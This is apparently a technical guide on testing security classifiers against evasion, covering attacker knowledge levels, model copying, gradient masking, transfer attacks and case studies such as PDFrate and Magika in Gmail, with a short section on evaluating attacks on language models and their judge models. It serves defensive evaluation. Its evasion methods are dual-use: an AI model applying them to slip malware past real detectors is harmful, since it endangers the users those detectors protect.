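If a system returns only verdicts, each answer has two possible values and carries at most one bit of information. Learning each of the 2,130 weights to ten bits of precision would take at least 21,300 answers. Rounded scores reveal more than verdicts but less than exact scores. A score with four decimal places can carry about 13 bits, while a label of "low", "medium" or "high" carries fewer than two. Hiding the exact score therefore slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

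Neural networks don't reduce to a set of simple equations like this, so an attacker would more often train an approximate copy on the model's answers, as in the Proofpoint case. An attacker who only wants to get one file through can skip the copy and keep changing the file until the classifier's verdict changes.

This route leaves more evidence than studying a client copy, because the queries reach the defender's servers. A provider can record which account sent each input, how many near-identical inputs it sent, and whether their scores moved steadily towards the threshold. Miller and colleagues had some success recognising such queries in batches, but an attacker who spreads them over many accounts will be harder to spot.

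The team can find out what attackers can learn about the model by opening an ordinary account, sending test inputs, and reading everything that comes back. The team should check headers, error messages, delivery failures and downloadable reports, since developers often put details there to help customers and may not think of those details as part of the model.

Researchers carried out the Chrome, Cylance and Proofpoint attacks, and their published accounts describe no criminal use. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces case records from MITRE, labels both the Proofpoint case (*ProofPoint Evasion*) and the Cylance case as an "Exercise". These cases are good evidence of what outsiders could learn about a model, but much weaker evidence of how often criminals try to learn it.

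### Public components and research papers

A private model may still have public parts. MITRE notes that organisations often take an openly available architecture and train it on their own data. An attacker who finds out which architecture an organisation used can build a more realistic substitute. The attacker won't have the deployed parameters, but may have most of the design and perhaps similar training data.

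PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* describes a test by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, of its own detector, which looks for messages between infected computers and the criminals who control them. The company's researchers built a stand-in from a published paper and trained it on data similar to the real detector's. The stand-in performed about as well as the real one, and the team used this approach to craft evasive traffic. The exercise supports assuming that attackers know the detector's design. It gives less support for assuming they know the training data, because the company's own staff were well placed to judge what counted as similar, and outsiders would have to guess.

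The team can check this route by identifying the public models, feature extractors and datasets in its training code, then searching its staff's papers, patents, talks and blog posts for mentions of them. Anyone can read this material, and the team will rarely know who has. A feature list in an old conference paper may be out of date, but the team should compare it with the current list before assuming so.

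### Insiders and theft

People who work on a model can usually copy it, and so can an intruder who gets into their accounts. Such access gives an attacker the model's parameters and often its training data and defences. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes an exercise at Microsoft in which a red team (staff who play attackers) had the target model and its data. The team prepared its evasive inputs offline, checked them through an exposed connection to the live system, and then used them successfully. Because most of the work happened offline, monitoring the live system was unlikely to reveal a long series of failed attempts.

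A model can also sit in places its owners have forgotten. Trend Micro, another security company, found 1,453 AI models in the container registries it examined, which are stores of packaged software that organisations use to set up their systems. The count covers AI models in general, so a security team can't use it to estimate how likely its own classifier is to be in a registry, but it is a reason to check.

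For this route, the team should list everyone who can download the model file, including contractors and automated accounts, and every place it is stored, including backups and test systems. Download logs can show whether someone has taken a copy, but only if logging was on at the time. If the team relies on other protections against insiders, as Miller and colleagues suggested, it should name them and check that they cover the model.

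### Detectors that outsiders can't reach

Some classifiers don't show their output to attackers. A network intrusion detector, for example, monitors traffic inside an organisation and sends alerts to the network staff. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that outsiders normally see neither its scores nor its decisions, which rules out attacks that depend on queries. An attacker could still change traffic at random, with inconsistent results, or try a transfer attack from a substitute trained on similar data. elShehaby and Matrawy consider these attacks without queries the most practical kind.

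The same researchers call white-box access to such systems "highly unrealistic" in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), but they gave the attacker full access in their experiments as a deliberately harsh test. A team can agree with them about real attackers and still run a white-box test, as long as it doesn't present the result as a forecast of real attacks.

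Their argument holds only if attackers can neither see the detector's verdicts nor get access to the model, and ordinary circumstances can break either condition. If the system blocks traffic instead of only raising an alert, the attacker may learn the verdict from the failed connection. If the organisation bought the detector from a vendor, the attacker may be able to buy one too and study it. An intrusion detector also has to catch people already inside the network, who may be able to read the alerts or reach the server that holds the model. The argument is strongest for a detector that the organisation trained itself, that only raises alerts, and that runs on a well-protected server.

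### An inventory for a particular system

The team can record the checks above in a short inventory. For each question, the inventory should include the answer, who could use the route (anyone, customers, or people inside the organisation), and who checked and when.

| Question | Where to look | What a "yes" gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Has the organisation published this model or a close relative? | Public releases, old versions, demonstrations, research code | The parameters, or a good substitute |
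| Does a copy run on customers' machines? | Installer, files on disk, memory, offline modes | The parameters, and usually the features and scores |
| Does the system show anyone a score? | Email headers, logs, error messages, reports | Material for training a copy |
| Can an outsider tell whether the classifier blocked an input? | Test account, delivery failures, dropped connections | Verdicts |
| Does the model use public components or data, or has anyone described its features? | Training code, papers, patents, talks | Part of the design, for a better substitute |
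| Who else could copy the model file? | Access lists, download logs, registries, backups | The parameters, and perhaps the training data and defences |

The team then decides which of these people to defend against and combines everything they could obtain. The result shows whether to test against a white-box, grey-box or black-box attacker. For a grey-box attacker, the team should list exactly which items the attacker knows. For grey-box and black-box attackers, it should also record whether they can submit inputs and whether they see scores, verdicts or nothing. It is safer to count a route as open until someone has checked it.

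Suppose a company scans email attachments on its own servers. It built its classifier from a public model and shows no scores, but anyone can learn the verdict on a file by sending it to their own account. If the company relies on other protections against insiders, it should test against a grey-box attacker who knows the public model and can submit files and see verdicts. If it later sells an offline version with the same parameters, customers can extract the model, so the company should then assume a white-box attacker for both versions.

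## Running a white-box test so that the result can be trusted

A team that assumes a white-box attacker has to simulate one, and the simulation may be much weaker than the attacker it represents. A poor test can therefore make a weak classifier look safe. People often call white-box tests conservative, meaning that they overestimate what real attackers can do, and this would be true of a perfect test.

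### Why extra knowledge can't hurt the attacker

Suppose two attackers start with the same malicious files, may change them in the same ways, and have the same time and computing power. The white-box attacker has a complete copy of the classifier, while the black-box attacker can only submit files to it and see the verdicts. The white-box attacker can imitate anything the black-box attacker does by running the same files through the copy, and can also use the classifier's parameters to look for a better attack. The white-box attacker's best possible success rate is therefore at least as high, and a classifier that really resists the white-box attacker also resists the black-box one.

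The reverse isn't true. A classifier may resist a black-box attacker only because that attacker couldn't find the evasions that exist.

This argument compares the best that each attacker could do, whereas a test measures what one simulation did. Let $S_w$ be the highest success rate the white-box attacker could reach, $S_b$ the highest the black-box attacker could reach, and $M_w$ the rate the team measured in its white-box test. Then

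$$S_b \le S_w \quad\text{and}\quad M_w \le S_w.$$

Neither inequality implies that $S_b \le M_w$. If the test evades the classifier 30% of the time, the worst-case evasion rate is at least 30%, and a real black-box attacker could still evade it more often than the test.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain that attacks bound the worst-case damage from below and certificates bound it from above. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit will alter the model's answer by more than a stated amount. Schwinn and colleagues report a significant gap between the two bounds, so the true worst case often remains uncertain. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are possible, but point out that a proof generally covers only the inputs that were checked,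 not new files.

### An example with 1,000 files

Suppose a team takes 1,000 malicious files that its classifier catches. In a white-box test, it produces working versions of 300 of them that the classifier labels harmless, and it reports a success rate of 30%. A second team that can see only the verdicts then gets 350 of the same files past the same classifier. If both teams could make the same changes to the files, the white-box test was too weak. A white-box attacker could have run the second team's attack on their own copy of the classifier, so the true white-box rate must be at least 35%.

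The teams should then compare their results file by file. Suppose 250 files evaded the classifier in both tests, another 50 only in the white-box test, and another 100 only in the black-box test. An attacker who could use either method would get 400 files past the classifier, so the worst-case evasion rate is at least 40%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a file as evading the classifier if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Counting this way can also reveal a weakness in the white-box attack that the totals don't show. Any file on which the black-box attack succeeded and the white-box attack failed would show that the white-box attack could be better, even if the black-box attack had succeeded on only 200 files and its lower total had looked reassuring.

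Before blaming the first test, the teams have to check that they used the same version of the classifier, the same threshold and the same rules about how files could be changed. If the second team could add a megabyte to each file and the first only a kilobyte, the extra successes may come from the larger limit. The teams may also have tested different systems, if the first tested the model by itself and the second attacked the whole product.

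Even a careful test may have to leave out the strongest attack. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* prepared its evasions against the early layers of a detector and then tried them on the complete system. An attack guided by the complete system's outputs would have required a slow emulation of the program at every step. The paper therefore describes its robustness figures as an upper bound, since an attacker who accepted the delay would do at least as well.

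### What the attacker may change

A white-box test covers less knowledgeable attackers only if it allows every change they can make. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 1,000 bytes may still fail when an attacker adds 100,000.

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for 30 Windows malware detectors. They used black-box attacks that replaced or added bytes in 5,000 programs without breaking them. The changes ranged from small alterations to megabytes of added data. For each detector, they plotted the detection rate against the number of bytes changed and converted the curve into a score between 0 and 1. The two highest scores were 0.80, for a tree-based model with hand-designed features, and 0.79, for a neural network that reads only about 100 kilobytes of each file.

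However, their curves crossed, and the network was more robust only after the attacker had added a few megabytes. A team that expects small changes would therefore choose a different detector from one that expects large changes, and neither team could make that choice from a single score. Some of the network's robustness may also come from reading only part of the input, because much of the added content may have fallen outside that part. An attack designed around that limit might do better.

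The benchmark also included six versions of this network with a design that can provide certificates. Its guarantees cover small changes and didn't carry over to large ones. These versions scored between 0.45 and 0.62, well below the original network. Ponte and colleagues lacked the resources to attack them directly, so they used evasions prepared against other detectors, which should have inflated the scores.

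A black-box benchmark is more informative when a detector fails than when it passes. One detector, which treats a program as a picture, had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.97 on ordinary files. Its robustness score was 0.01, and even the weakest attacks defeated it. A white-box attacker with the same abilities could do at least as much damage, so a white-box test isn't needed to reject this detector. The tree-based model's score of 0.80 doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who has a copy of it.

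### Gradient masking

Many white-box attacks use the gradient to find the small changes to an input that would most help it evade the classifier. A defence can make the gradient useless for this even though evasive inputs still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a classifier gives a file the score $0.9 - 0.1v$, where $v$ is a number the attacker can raise, and blocks the file if the score is 0.5 or more. The gradient is $-0.1$, so a gradient-based attack raises $v$ and gets through once $v$ passes 4. The defender now rounds $v$ down to a whole number before the model sees it. The score then falls in steps, and between steps the gradient is zero, so the attack stalls. But a file with $v = 5$ still scores 0.4 and gets through. A tester who computes the gradient without the rounding, but tests each file with it, will find such a file quickly.

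*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this approximation, among other methods, to re-test nine published defences for image classifiers, all from one year of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences resisted white-box attackers, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences depended on masked gradients. Some of these used steps like the rounding above, some used randomness, and others passed the input through so many stages of calculation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control.

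The new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence had set for its attacker. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defences and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it classifies them correctly. One of them kept 47% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 images. Its designers had already run all the checks for masking that the re-testers recommended.

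Later defences often failed in the same way. Schwinn and colleagues, citing a 2020 study by Florian Tramèr and others, write that later tests found flaws in most of the new defences that lacked proofs. These tests often used standard attacks that already existed when the defence was published, so the original evaluators could have found many of the failures themselves.

Re-testing is also rare and slow. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, one paper re-tested earlier defences. They also report that the ICLR re-testers spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than attacking them. A company can save its testers most of the rebuilding by giving them the running system and a simple way to submit files.

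Gradient masking needs particular attention in malware detection because many detectors use decision trees. A tree's score changes only when a feature crosses one of its cut-off points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even if nobody intended this as a defence. A failed gradient attack on such a model is therefore no evidence of security. The tester can still use an exact copy of the detector, but has to search by trying altered files and keeping those that lower the score.

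### Altering features and altering files

Many malware classifiers work from a list of numbers calculated from a program, such as its file size, how many text strings it contains and how often each byte value occurs. A white-box tester can change these numbers directly, which is fast and suits gradient methods. Researchers call this a feature-space attack. A problem-space attack, like the one Ponte and colleagues used, changes the program itself, which in turn changes the numbers.

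A feature-space attack can overstate the danger, because there may be no working program with the feature values it finds. The values depend on one another, so increasing one byte value's share of a file reduces the share of others. A program also can't drop a function it needs just because that function makes the classifier more likely to flag it.

A feature-space test that permits only small changes can also lead a team to protect the wrong features. Adding text to the end of a file is easy, as the Cylance case showed, but it changes the size, string count and byte frequencies together, possibly by a lot. The test may exclude this attack while allowing tiny changes to features that no attacker can control.

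Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against small, mathematically defined changes will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions. This is reasonable for images, because an image with slightly different pixels is still an image, but it is much less certain for programs, which must still work after they are changed.

A feature-space test is conservative only if its limits include the feature values of every working file the attacker could make. If a thorough search within those limits finds no evasion, the team has good reason to think that attackers won't find a working one either. In any other case, the team has to build and test actual files.

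Testers then have to check that the altered inputs still work. For malware, they can run the original and altered versions in a sandbox (an isolated computer for observing programs) and compare what they do. Some malware recognises a sandbox and stays inactive, so if neither version does anything, the altered one has not passed the check. An altered phishing page still has to deceive visitors, so Miao and colleagues tested theirs on people. Altered network traffic still has to carry out the attacker's instructions.

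### Carrying out the test

The team starts by writing down its threat model, the version of the system, the threshold and the changes it will allow. The attacks should stay within these limits. An attack outside them may show that the defence has little practical use, which a team protecting a product may want to know. But Carlini and colleagues say such an attack doesn't disprove the claims made for the defence, so the team should report it separately.

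The tester should next run adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested. Published attacks with their default settings aren't enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defences. The tester should work out why this defence might stop the usual attacks, then design one that avoids the obstacle. If the team trained the model on a certain attack, it should test with others, since the model may have learned to resist only the one used in training. Several different attacks are more useful than many versions of the same one. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that people who have just worked hard on a defence find it easy to believe in it, so it may help to have someone else do the testing.

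The test should also attack every part of the system. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, researchers altered 700 malicious programs to represent attackers with the same abilities but different knowledge. In the standard version of the detector, signatures stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25% when the attacker knew and avoided them. Having a copy of the machine-learning model made little difference to either figure. A tester who attacked only the model would have overestimated how well the signatures stop an attacker who knows them.

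The team then varies the attack budget (the amount of change allowed) and plots the success rate at each level. With no limit on changes, an attack on an image classifier should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with a different one. An attack on a malware classifier may still fail, because the changed file must work as malware. The team can temporarily drop that constraint to check its tools. If the attack fails even when it can turn the file into a harmless one, something is wrong with the attack.

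To check whether an attack has searched long enough, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. On common image tests, they found that gradient attacks usually stopped improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks could need over 100,000 queries. Both 2026 Windows studies stopped at 500 queries. The image figures don't transfer directly to programs, but an attacker allowed more queries may well have succeeded more often than either study found.

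The team can also compare the attack with random changes to the input. Carlini and colleagues recommend a few hundred thousand random trials on each of about a hundred inputs. This may be impractical for a slow malware detector. At four seconds per trial, running 200,000 trials on each of a hundred files would take one machine about two and a half years. The team can run fewer trials, or test only the fast layers, as long as it reports having done so.

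The comparisons in the table can reveal a weak test. They come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and from Carlini and colleagues. The tests compared in each row should use the same files and permit the same changes, except where the row varies them.

| Comparison | Expected result | What to suspect otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| White-box and black-box attacks | The white-box attack evades at least as many files, and misses few that the other evades | Masked gradients or a poor white-box attack |
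| Attacks with many steps and with one step | More steps do better | A search that gets stuck |
| Large and small budgets | Success never falls as the budget grows | A mistake in the attack |
| Designed attacks and random changes | Random changes find nothing new | A search that misses easy evasions |
| Defended and undefended models | The attack easily evades the undefended model | A broken attack, or some other part of the system blocking it |
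| Randomness on and off | The attack succeeds with the randomness off | A broken attack |

Passing all of these checks doesn't prove that the test was strong enough. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could satisfy their whole checklist, and ask readers not to follow it mechanically.

Finally, the team reports clean accuracy and false alarms alongside the attack results, because a classifier that blocked every file would resist every evasion but be useless. Both Windows studies set their detectors to block about 1% of harmless files where the design allowed it, which makes comparing those detectors fairer. But a mail service that receives a million harmless attachments a day would block 10,000 of them at that rate. If it can tolerate only 100, it has to raise the threshold and repeat the attacks.

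The report should also say what happens to files that the system can't analyse. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* excluded these files to avoid distorting the comparison. A working product has to either let such a file through or block it. If it lets the file through, an attacker may be able to evade the classifier by making the analysis fail, and a test that excludes these files will miss this.

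### Reading someone else's result

The same checks help a team judge a defence it might buy or copy. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports several attacks on a malware classifier that reduces the precision of its features when it is uncertain. A standard attack evaded the defended classifier 37.2% of the time, while an attack adapted to the defence evaded it only 31.5% of the time. The paper describes the similar results across attacks as a sign of genuine robustness.

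Carlini and colleagues hold that an adaptive attack that does worse than an ordinary one needs more work. This one stopped after at most 50 queries, which may have been too few for it to succeed. Its rate of 31.5% is therefore a poor estimate of the worst case, though it doesn't prove that the defence masks gradients. The paper's headline rate of 34.4% also understates the worst case, because it is an average over several attacks. An attacker who could choose among them would succeed at least as often as the best one, which reached 37.2%, and more often if different attacks worked on different files.

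The paper also reports that attacks that took account of the Windows file format succeeded 29.3% of the time before checks on the altered files and 24.9% after. The drop fits the concern that feature-space results include programs that couldn't exist. But the checks it describes looked at file structure, and a file with a valid structure may still fail to do what the malware's author wanted.

### Why evaluation is getting harder

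Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers are moving to problems that are even harder to test well. They write that many evaluations still lack rigour even for the field's early problems, which were simpler because the attacker wanted a wrong label, the limits on changes to the input were clear, and errors were easy to count.

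Their main concern is large language models, which produce open-ended text. People may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so researchers often use another model to judge it. That judge makes mistakes, and an attack may fool it too. A defence that filters its answers with the same judge will get a perfect score regardless of how well it works. Searching for the worst input is also harder, because words can't be changed gradually as pixels can. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people still found worse inputs than automated attacks did. Schwinn and colleagues add that automated attacks often fell well short of 100% success even against undefended language models, so a low success rate against a defended one is hard to interpret.

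Most of these problems don't apply to a classifier that labels programs, because the tester can still check whether the file works and whether the classifier labelled it harmless. They are more relevant to a phishing email filter, where the attacker has to find new wording and someone has to judge whether the message would still persuade its reader. Even more of them apply to a security product that uses a language model to reach its verdict.

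Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without saying so, which prevents other researchers from repeating a test. A security team that buys a detector with automatic updates faces the same problem with its own results. It can record the version it tested and keep the altered files, then run them again after each update. If the new version catches them all, this shows only that the old evasions no longer work, and the team still has to adapt its attacks to the new version.

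## Measuring how much missing knowledge costs the attacker

A team that expects a grey-box or black-box attacker needs to know how much less often that attacker would succeed than one with a complete copy of the model. Keeping the model private achieves little if the two succeed almost equally often. If the attacker without the parameters succeeds far less often, the white-box success rate overstates the danger from outsiders, and the model is worth keeping private.

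The team can measure how much missing knowledge hinders an attacker by running the same test with simulated attackers who differ only in what they know. An attacker who lacks the model's parameters will often try a transfer attack, which uses an evasion built on a substitute model against the real one. Most studies of this effect therefore measure how often such evasions also work on the real model.

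### Why an evasion works on a second model

Models trained for the same task learn from similar examples and pick up many of the same patterns, including some that are easy to fake. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) argues that attacks transfer between models because different learning methods rely on the same general statistical properties of the data. If harmless documents usually name an author and malicious ones don't, most methods will treat an author's name as a sign that a document is harmless. If an attacker finds that a substitute model does this, the target probably does too.

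For attacks that use gradients, the explanation can be more exact. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier work by Sanghyun Hong and others, who argued that evasions transfer when the gradients of the two models point in similar directions. Suppose the attacker may make a small change of length $\epsilon$ to the numbers the model reads. Let $w$ be the target's gradient, $v$ the substitute's, and $\theta$ the angle between them. An attacker who knows $w$ can lower the target's score by about $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. An attacker who has to follow $v$ instead lowers it by about

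$$\epsilon\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta .$$

If $\cos\theta$ is 0.5, the second attacker needs a change twice as large for the same effect. In this simple picture, evasion is still possible with missing knowledge, but the attacker has to change the input more.

Several substitutes can reduce that penalty. Imagine that each model's gradient is the sum of a part of length $a$, which all the models share, and a part of length $b$, which is peculiar to that model and unrelated to the others. When the attacker averages the gradients of $n$ substitutes, the peculiar parts largely cancel out, and

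$$\cos\theta_n=\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2/n}} .$$

With $a=b$, one substitute gives 0.50, four give 0.63 and a hundred give 0.70. The value never exceeds 0.71, because no number of substitutes can reveal the part specific to the target. Real models don't fit the formula exactly, but it shows why extra substitutes help a lot at first and less later.

The attacker also needs labelled examples to train a substitute. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, sorts attackers by what they know of the original data, what the target returns, and whether they know its architecture. The quality of the attacker's own dataset depends heavily on how well they understand the original task.

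### PDFrate in 2014

Šrndić and Laskov made an early measurement on a working system, PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files for malware. The score was the percentage of decision trees, in a random forest of 1,000, that classified the file as malicious. The designers had published much of the method. The researchers could calculate 135 of PDFrate's 202 features and alter 68.

They took 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have made evasion harder. All but three scored 100% before the attack. The researchers then simulated four attackers who all knew the features. One knew nothing else, one also had the training data, one had the algorithm, and one had both. Attackers without the training data used a substitute collection of the same size from other sources. Attackers without the algorithm trained a support vector machine, which separates the two classes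 quite differently from a random forest.

The researchers tried two methods. The first altered a malicious file so that its features resembled those of a harmless one. The second followed the gradient of the support vector machine, so it couldn't be used on a random forest. Both added only content that PDF readers ignore, and a separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. The table gives the median PDFrate score after each attack. A lower score is better for the attacker.

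| What the attacker knew | Imitating harmless files | Following a substitute's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 42% | 34% |
| Features and algorithm | 37% | Not applicable |
| Features and training data | Between 28% and 42% | 29% |
| Features, algorithm and training data | 28% | Not applicable |

Full knowledge improved the imitation attack by 14 points. But an attacker who knew only the features could use the gradient method instead and come within 6 points of the best result. Šrndić and Laskov had expected knowledge to matter more. They concluded that an attacker mainly needed to know the features and could largely replace the rest with substitutes.

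How much those 6 points matter depends on the threshold, which PDFrate's designers had not specified. If the service had blocked files that scored 50% or more, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed under every attack except the weakest. With a threshold of 30%, the typical file from the best-informed attacker would have passed, but the typical file from the gradient attacker who knew only the features would not. A team should therefore measure the gap at the threshold it uses.

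Missing training data also made it harder for the attacker to judge whether altered files would evade detection. The attacker who knew the algorithm but not the training data could test the files on a local random forest, which gave them a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave the same files 37%. With the right training data, the median scores were 29% on the local model and 28% on PDFrate. An attacker who can't test a file against the real system may therefore overestimate its chance of getting through.

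Every attacker in the study knew a large share of the features. Šrndić and Laskov thought that hiding enough of them was the only way to protect a classifier built on hand-picked features, but they didn't test an attacker who had to guess the features. PDFrate was also unusually easy to study, because its designers had documented it well and didn't retrain the model.

### Wrong labels and mismatched models

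Later studies of images found larger gaps. One reason is that some attacks are targeted, which means the model has to give a wrong label the attacker has chosen. A second model may make a mistake without giving that label, and this counts as success only if the attack is untargeted.

Miller and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted evasion in 2019 on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 colour images in 100 categories. Their attacker trained an 8-layer substitute by querying a 16-layer target model. Untargeted evasions transferred over 80% of the time, and targeted ones 56%. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) cites a wider gap for one earlier attack, whose success rate reached 87.9% on some models when untargeted and about 20% at best when targeted.

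An attacker does not face this difficulty against a detector with only two labels, because a malicious file has only one possible wrong label. The untargeted figures are therefore the closer comparison for most security classifiers. The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters more for a model that sorts threats into families or sends files to different scanners.

The attacker's model may also differ from the target in several ways at once. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight combinations, based on whether the attacker and the defender match in the source of their data, the architecture of their models, and the balance between classes in their training sets. The name DUMB comes from these three conditions.

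The researchers first tried to test the commercial models of large technology companies, but didn't know how to train a suitable substitute. So they built a testbed with three tasks, which were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They collected pictures for each task from both Bing and Google, and trained 72 models with three architectures and four class balances. They then ran nearly 13,000 tests using seven published attacks and six simple alterations, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black box.

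Architecture made the biggest difference. Attacks worked much better when the attacker's and defender's models shared an architecture, and most barely worked otherwise. The best attack overall was the only one of the seven designed to transfer between models. The simple alterations, which need no model, beat the published attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, and did so most often when the architectures differed. An attacker with a poor substitute model may therefore do as well with a crude change as with a sophisticated one.

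Class balance also mattered, as it was easier to disguise the rarer class than the more common one. This could be a problem for malware detectors, whose training data often contains far more harmless files than malicious ones. The evidence about data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the other direction, which doesn't show how much an attacker would have gained from using the same source as the target.

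The attackers' different tasks may explain why the result for architecture seems to conflict with PDFrate, where an attacker did well with an entirely different type of model. The attacker facing PDFrate knew what many of the features measured and could move some of them deep into the range of harmless files, where most models would classify a file as harmless. An image attacker who has to keep the picture recognisable may only just cross the substitute's boundary, and that boundary may lie elsewhere in a model with another architecture. Alecci and colleagues also describe their tasks as toy-like and call for tests on spam, malware and network intrusion.

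### Magika and Gmail

Nasr and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 on Magika, a file-type classifier in daily use. They tested an attacker with the real parameters, attackers with substitutes of varying quality, and a series of defences. All the tests used the same 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika could then recognise.

Gmail can't run its most thorough scanners on every attachment, so it first checks for known signatures and then uses Magika to help choose a scanner that specialises in the file's type. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner, and the attacker avoids the harder job of evading that scanner. Magika's designers had not claimed that it could resist such attacks and had invited people to look for them. Gmail had adopted it because it identified many file types more accurately than the older tools.

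The researchers began with a white-box attacker and ignored whether the altered files would still open. Changing five bytes made Magika mislabel 90% of the files. Five bytes were enough because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its size, so they make up about 0.3% of the model's input.

They then added the working-input constraint for seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and JavaScript. Most formats have places, such as comments, whose contents don't affect how the file behaves, and the researchers changed only those bytes. Changing 13 bytes misrouted 90% of the files, and changing more misrouted all of them. Office documents needed the most changes. The attack needed more changed bytes under the constraint but still worked. The two tests used different mixes of file types, so they don't show exactly how many more bytes the constraint required. Nasr and colleagues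 also didn't check that the files kept their malicious function, except for those used in their demonstration.

These percentages describe Magika alone. To find out whether a misrouted file could get through Gmail, the researchers obtained Google's permission and sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. The test had several conditions:

- They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that Gmail's signature check wouldn't stop it first.
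- They removed the file extension. Gmail appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner whatever Magika made of it, and it refused files ending in ".exe" at once.
- They altered the file to get past an older kind of file-type check as well as Magika.

Gmail delivered the message. The attachment opened normally on one version of Ubuntu, but on other systems the recipient might have had to restore the file extension, which would give a cautious person a chance to notice something wrong. The weakness in Magika could therefore defeat the whole pipeline, but the researchers demonstrated this with only one file, chosen for the purpose, so the test doesn't show how often it would happen.

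### Taking away the parameters

Nasr and colleagues next asked what would happen if Gmail replaced the published model with a private one. They assumed an attacker who knew the architecture and training method and could collect similar data, but had neither the new parameters nor the exact training set. To simulate this attacker, they gathered 20 million files and trained substitute models on them.

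As described earlier, success with ten bytes changed fell from 90% to 35% when the attacker had only one retrained substitute. That 55-point drop is a fair measure of how much knowing the parameters helped that attacker, though it may be slightly too small, since the white-box attack had already reached 90% with five bytes. An outsider might have done worse than 35% with less data than Google's researchers could collect.

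The attacker could recover the lost success rate by training more substitutes or by changing more bytes. Training more substitutes brought the rate back close to the white-box figure. The two methods are partly interchangeable, because as the researchers added substitutes, they needed to change fewer bytes to reach a 50% or 90% success rate, as the formula for averaged gradients would suggest.

An attacker with little computing power can alter more of the file instead. Nasr and colleagues use the number of changed bytes to compare defences and to show how fragile the model is, but they point out that it is a poor measure of effort for malware writers, who already produce files that differ almost completely from one another.

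The 35% is also a share of files. As with repeated attempts against a randomised defence, an attacker with five different malicious files, any of which would serve, has about an 88% chance of getting at least one past Magika if their chances are independent. Real files are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Even so, a gap that looks wide for a single file can be narrow for an attacker who needs only one success.

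### Comparing the defences

Nasr and colleagues tested six ways of making the private model harder to attack from outside. Three of them (retraining, a different architecture, and hidden positions for the bytes that Magika reads) came up earlier as possible secrets. They lowered accuracy on ordinary files only slightly or not at all, but attackers with enough substitutes could overcome much of the protection.

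The fourth defence was adversarial training. The researchers altered files to fool the public model and trained the private one to label them correctly. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when they trained on ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when they trained on 15-byte changes. The model resisted changes up to the size it had trained on, but attackers who made larger changes succeeded almost every time. Attackers could also train their substitute models in the same way, so the researchers did not pursue this defence further.

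Šrndić and Laskov had seen a similar weakness in PDFrate. Its designers had proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. This worked well against that attack, but accuracy fell below 10% when the attacker used a different one.

The fifth defence, similarity unpairing, targets the cause of transfer. The defender adjusts the model it intends to publish so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's, while keeping its labels accurate. This hindered an attacker who had only the published model, but one who trained further substitutes by the same method needed far fewer changes to reach a 90% success rate.

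The sixth defence combined hidden processing with dissimilar gradients. AES, the standard method of encrypting data, scrambles 16-byte blocks in a series of rounds controlled by a secret key. Nasr and colleagues trained and ran the model on bytes that had been through one round. This left enough of the patterns that distinguish file types for the model to learn, but made its gradients hard to reproduce without the key. Further rounds reduced accuracy considerably, and full encryption would have destroyed the patterns. The single round took less than a microsecond per file.

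The researchers then simulated a well-resourced attacker who had 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key. This attacker succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. Google put the defence into Gmail.

| Defence | Result against attackers with more resources | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained parameters | Success approaches the white-box rate | Little or no loss |
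| Different architecture | Success rises, with no guarantee of evasion | Little or no loss |
| Hidden byte positions | Success above 90% | Little or no loss |
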